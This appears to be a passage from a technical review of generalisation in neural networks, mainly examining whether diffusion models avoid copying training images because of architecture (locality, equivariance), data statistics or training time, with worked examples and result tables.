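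In deep factorisations with a rank-one target, the architecture and the weight distribution are enough for generalisation, and gradient descent adds little. When Alexander and colleagues used hidden matrices of rank two and 22 measurements, gradient descent did worse at larger depths because it found matrices that fitted the data but had a lower effective rank than the hidden one.

For ReLU networks, the embedding results show that random weights can reach a low error without gradient descent if a small network explains the data. They do not rule out that gradient descent would do better. Because the bound shrinks as 1/n, it is consistent with Pakman and colleagues' finding that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally narrows as the training set grows.

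### Distance from practical networks

The guarantees require a lot of data for networks of realistic size. Suppose a network with three layers of 10 units each is contained in one with ten layers of 1,000 units each. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.01, Madhow and Wang's general formula gives a bound below 1 only with more than about seven million times C examples, where C is an unspecified constant. The larger network has about nine million weights. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that randomly drawing weights that fit the data is an unrealistic way to train a network.

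The assumption that a small network explains the data is also hard to check. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small such a network would have to be for their bound to match the error rates of real ImageNet classifiers. To match ResNet-18's error rate of about 30%, the network could have only an eighth of ResNet-18's channels and about 241,000 weights. To match ResNet-50's error rate of 25%, it could have only a twentieth of ResNet-50's channels and about 159,000 weights. Nobody knows whether networks of these sizes could classify ImageNet without errors, and standard training might not find them even if they exist.

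None of these theorems directly covers the deep image prior, because the pixels of a single image are not independent examples. However, the width theorem has a close parallel in the wide generators that Cheng and colleagues studied. When these generators use the anti-symmetric function erf and no upsampling, white noise stays white noise, so the known pixels carry no information about the missing ones.

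## Generators trained on data: what architecture adds in diffusion models

An untrained generator has seen no example images, so it depends on its architecture to favour plausible ones. A diffusion model learns from thousands or millions of images, but if it fitted them perfectly, it would only copy them. Real models produce new images, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the architecture, the statistics of the data or the length of training.

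### Why a perfect fit only copies

A diffusion model is a denoiser that a sampler applies many times. In training, one takes an image x from the dataset, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to get y, and adjusts the network D to minimise the average of

‖x − D(y, σ)‖²

over many images and noise levels. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, moves it a small way towards the denoiser's output, and repeats this while lowering the noise level to zero.

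For a finite dataset, the exact minimiser has a simple formula:

D*(y, σ) = Σ_i w_i x_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖y − x_i‖² / (2σ²)).

The x_i are the training images and the weights w_i sum to 1. Suppose there are only two training images, and a noisy image has squared distances of 100 and 110 from them. At σ = 10, the weights are 51% and 49%, so the output is a blend. At σ = 1, they are 99.3% and 0.7%. Moving towards the nearer image raises its weight further, so the sampler ends at an exact copy of it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, identify this positive feedback as the mechanism of memorisation.

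A model that generates new images has therefore not reached the minimum of its training loss. Similarly, the deep image prior removes noise only because it has not yet fully fitted its target. Most ways of missing the minimum would give poor images, so the question is why trained networks miss it in a way that gives good ones.

### Two networks trained on different faces

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of U-Nets on 80 × 80 pixel photographs of faces. Each network in a pair learned from N faces, with N between 1 and 100,000, and the two shared no training images. Both then generated images from the same starting noise.

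With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that were in neither set, although they still produced different faces from some starting noise. The researchers saw the same convergence with 20,000 small pictures of bedrooms and a convolutional network that never shrinks its input.

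At that point the result hardly depends on which images the network saw. This does not prove that the learned distribution is correct, because two networks with the same bias could agree on the same wrong answer. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore examined the denoiser's Jacobian, here the matrix of how each output pixel changes with each input pixel, not with each weight. Their networks have no additive constants, and the Jacobian is approximately symmetric, so the denoiser's output is close to

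D(y) = Σ_k λ_k ⟨y, e_k⟩ e_k.

The denoiser splits the noisy image into patterns e_k and keeps a fraction λ_k of each. A fixed low-pass filter has the same form, but the denoiser's patterns depend on the image. For faces, they are waves that run along contours and across smooth regions, and the denoiser keeps less of the higher-frequency waves. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. Because the patterns follow the edges, the denoiser can remove noise beside an edge without blurring it.

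The patterns might only reflect what faces look like. To test this, the researchers trained a U-Net on 100,000 images of a disk that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness. When the noise is weak, the best denoiser for these images keeps only five patterns, one for each way the image can vary. Its squared error is 5σ², compared with 6,400σ² in the noisy image, an improvement of 31 dB.

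The U-Net found those five patterns but also kept waves along the disk's edge and in the background, and it kept more of them as the noise weakened. Nothing in the data justifies keeping these waves, so the tendency to keep them must come from the architecture or the fitting procedure. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also tried synthetic images of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, for which such waves are nearly ideal in theory. On these images, the U-Net's error fell at close to the best possible rate as the noise decreased.

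### A sampler built from locality and equivariance

Kamb and Ganguli explain the new images with two constraints of convolutional networks. Locality means each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. Translation equivariance means shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They calculated the best denoiser under each constraint without training a network.

Equivariance alone adds little, because the best equivariant denoiser produces shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, each pixel has its own set of weights, which depend on how well the patch around it matches the patches at the same position in the training images. Distant parts of the picture can then converge on different training images. With both constraints, a patch can match training patches from any position:

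D_p(y) = Σ_q w_q c_q, with w_q proportional to exp(−‖y_p − q‖² / (2σ²)).

Here y_p is the patch of the noisy image around pixel p, q runs over all patches in the training set, and c_q is the central pixel of q. The formula leaves out a rescaling of the images. Non-local means uses nearly the same weights but takes its patches from the noisy image itself.

Kamb and Ganguli prove that if this process settles, every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. The result is a mosaic of training patches that agree where they overlap. Their simplest example uses 3 × 3 patches and two training images, one all black and one all white. An image is then a valid output if every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. On a 32 × 32 grid whose edges wrap around, colouring each of the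 16 pairs of adjacent columns black or white already gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 valid images.

Many convolutional networks pad the image with zeros, which breaks equivariance because a patch containing these zeros must lie near the border. The full theory therefore matches border patches only with border patches.

### How well the sampler predicts trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli gave their sampler and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images one by one. The table shows the median r² between the paired images, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

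| Dataset | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA faces, 32 × 32 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The sampler even reproduced mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, its patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

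The U-Net's score on faces comes from the version with locality but without equivariance. The ResNet's output at a pixel depends on at most 17 × 17 input pixels, so near the centre of the image it has no information about the border. The U-Net's receptive field, the input area that can affect an output pixel, covers the whole image, so the network can treat each position differently. This helps when eyes and mouths always appear in the same places.

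These predictions depend on a patch size that Kamb and Ganguli fitted to the trained networks at each noise level, rather than derived from first principles. They found that the patch size shrinks as the noise falls. The theory explains the effects of a given degree of locality, but not why the networks have that degree.

Attention layers, which can combine values from anywhere in the image, weaken the agreement. For a public U-Net with attention layers, trained on CIFAR-10, the sampler's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact minimiser. In the largest group of outputs, the network's picture resembled the patch mosaic but contained a more coherent object, separated from a smoother background.

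Locality and equivariance are also not enough for some models of discrete data. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to models that work on tokens instead of continuous pixel values. The two constraints lead to an explicit theory when the noise replaces tokens with random ones. When the noise masks tokens, the paper has to add further assumptions about the architecture and the optimisation.

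Locality probably matters most at intermediate noise levels. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found that averages over small patches agree with the exact minimiser when the noise is very weak or very strong. At intermediate levels they differ from it, as trained networks do at about the same levels. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* similarly describes a narrow transition during sampling in which no local denoiser can match the exact one, and reports finding this transition on MNIST.

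### The case that locality comes from the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, object that most U-Nets can use the whole image, and that transformers, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels, also generate new images. They trace locality to correlations between pixels in the dataset.

The analysis starts from the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser. Like the Gaussian process restoration described earlier, it splits an image into patterns and keeps more of those whose variance is large compared with the noise. Here the patterns are the principal components of the training images, so the variances come from the data rather than the architecture.

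An example with two pixels shows how this produces locality. Both pixels have variance 1, and their correlation across the dataset is 0.9. When the noise variance is 1, the filter estimates the first pixel with a weight of 0.37 on that pixel and 0.28 on the other. When the noise variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels are uncorrelated, the second weight is zero at every noise level. In ordinary photographs, correlation falls with distance, so the filter uses a neighbourhood that shrinks as the noise weakens. Kamb and Ganguli measured the same trend in trained networks.

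Lukoianov and colleagues then measured sensitivity fields, which show how strongly each input pixel affects a given output pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net, a diffusion transformer and the Wiener filter had similar fields. On centred portraits, the U-Net's fields varied with position and followed facial features instead of forming compact patches.

They also built a sampler that takes the shape of each pixel's patch from the Wiener filter and does not impose equivariance. The table compares how well several samplers predict the outputs of a U-Net without attention, measured by average r².

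| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Square patches, with equivariance | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Patches shaped by a trained network's sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Patches shaped by pixel correlations | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same U-Net, trained from other starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

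The second row shows results for Kamb and Ganguli's sampler, which had reached 0.90 on CIFAR-10 in their own tests. The two scores may differ because the two teams predicted the outputs of different U-Nets, and differences in implementation may also have contributed. If the choice of U-Net explains much of the gap, the data alone cannot determine what a network generates. On MNIST, even the best sampler predicts the network's outputs far less well than a second copy of the network does.

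### Changing the data while keeping the architecture

The dispute can be tested by training one architecture on data with altered pixel statistics. Lukoianov and colleagues did this by adding a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image and training a new U-Net on the altered images. The W had a single random colour in each image, so its pixels were correlated across the dataset even when they were far apart. At low noise levels, where a U-Net normally relies on adjacent pixels, the new network's sensitivity field took the shape of the W.

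Convolution therefore does not force a U-Net to be local. But the experiment does not explain why the network avoids copying, since the exact minimiser has access to the same correlations and still reproduces the training images. The Wiener filter avoids copying because it is linear, and linearity is also a restriction on the denoiser. An explanation based on data statistics must still account for why trained networks behave somewhat like linear filters. In the abstract of their revised version, Lukoianov and colleagues grant that architectures influence image quality but write that their "primary role is to capture locality patterns inherent in the data".

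Kadkhodaie and colleagues had earlier altered the data much more drastically, shuffling the pixels of 100,000 faces in the same random order and training a convolutional network to denoise them. Shuffling does not make the task harder in principle, because one could unshuffle a noisy image, denoise it and shuffle it again. The Wiener filter would do equally well on the original and shuffled faces, because shuffling only reorders the rows and columns of the covariance matrix. But the convolutional network did much worse on the shuffled faces.

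The network trained on shuffled faces did learn something about their structure. After unshuffling, its patterns still followed the features of the face, though they were noisier and less well aligned. A convolutional network can learn relations between distant pixels from data, but it learns relations between neighbours far more easily. The W added one simple long-range relation, whereas the shuffle made nearly all the useful relations long-range.

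### Changing the architecture while keeping the data

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) ran the reverse experiment by training variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and generating images from the same starting noise.

| U-Net | Generated images |
|---|---|
| Three pooling layers (standard) | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
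| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Three pooling layers, fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Three pooling layers, wrap-around borders | Images that ignore position |

Each additional pooling layer shrinks the grid and so enlarges the receptive field. The last two variants have the same receptive field as the standard network but still give different results, so locality is not the only thing that matters. The statistics of the data were identical throughout, so they cannot explain the differences either.

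Locality is not necessary for generating new images either. Levine and Weiss trained fully connected networks, which have no built-in bias towards nearby pixels, on the same faces. A network with 1,000 hidden units copied the training images, while networks with 500 and 100 units produced new but less detailed ones. They also prove that a linear denoiser generates samples from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the data. These samples are new, but they capture only the averages and pairwise correlations in the faces.

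The pooling experiment has a confounder. Adding or removing a level usually changes the number of weights, and Levine and Weiss trained every network for 500 passes through the data. The network with four pooling layers may have copied because it memorised sooner. If so, the standard network might also have copied after longer training.

### Diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer mostly uses attention layers where a U-Net uses convolutions. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two architectures at equal compute on 32 × 32 images. With 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the transformer had a smaller gap between its denoising scores on training and test images than the U-Net. With 100,000, both gaps were small. Convolution is therefore not necessary for a diffusion model to generalise.

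The transformer's Jacobian did not have the wave patterns that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found in U-Nets. Lukoianov and colleagues measured similar sensitivity fields in the two architectures, but they averaged those fields over 32 samples. Both results can hold, because networks with similar average sensitivity to each pixel can still process individual images differently.

As the training set grew from 10 to 100,000 images, the transformer's attention became more concentrated around each pixel. The architecture stayed the same, which supports the view that networks learn locality from data. An and colleagues then imposed locality by restricting some of the 12 attention layers to small windows. The table shows the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower values being better.

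| Attention | CelebA, 10,000 images | CelebA, 100,000 images | ImageNet, 10,000 images | ImageNet, 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 9.7 | 2.6 | 52.6 | 17.3 |
| First six layers restricted | 8.5 | 2.5 | 43.9 | 18.1 |
| First nine layers restricted, smaller windows | 7.2 | 3.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |

The strongest restriction gave the best results with 10,000 images and the worst with 100,000. A built-in preference for nearby pixels can apparently make up for limited data, but it hurts once the network has enough examples to learn which pixels matter. The position of the restricted layers also matters. Restricting the last six layers instead of the first six raised the FID on 10,000 CelebA images to 18.1, almost twice that of the unrestricted network.

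### Training time, model size and optimisation

None of this explains why a U-Net usually doesn't copy its training images even when it can. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* attributes this mainly to early stopping. Its experiments used only U-Nets, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and varied the network size from 3 to 201 million weights, the batch size and the learning rate (the step size).

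With 2,048 training images, the U-Net first generated new images and later near-copies of the training images. The number of steps before memorisation began was proportional to the size of the training set, as two other groups had found in 2025. With 16,384 images, memorisation took about eight times as many steps to begin as with 2,048. If the rule extends to 100 million images, it would take nearly 50,000 times as many steps as with 2,048, far more than any normal training run.

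Larger networks began to memorise sooner but produced better images before that point. More training data also improved the images but delayed memorisation, so the ratio of weights to training images cannot predict both image quality and memorisation. Smaller batches and larger learning rates improved the best images produced before memorisation, so the optimiser affects what the network learns as well as how long it takes.

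The researchers regard the absence of copying in large models as mostly explained, and think it is more important to find out what a network learns before it starts to memorise. Stopping training early ensures that the images are new, but not that they are good. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the distance between the generated and real distributions fell, rose and fell again during training, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Because every network was a U-Net, the study cannot show how much the image quality before memorisation depends on that architecture.

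### An experiment that varies all three

The existing experiments change the data, the architecture or the training, but rarely more than one at a time. A more decisive test would be to train a U-Net and a transformer on both ordinary and shuffled faces and compare them throughout training. The transformer's position codes would have to be random, because the usual ones are similar for neighbouring positions and so reveal which pixels are close together.

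Shuffling should harm the U-Net but not the transformer if convolution supplies a preference for neighbours, and it should harm neither if only the statistics of the data matter. Comparing the networks over the course of training would show whether the U-Net merely learns long-range relations more slowly. If so, its disadvantage on shuffled faces should shrink with time, provided the dataset is large enough that memorisation does not begin first.
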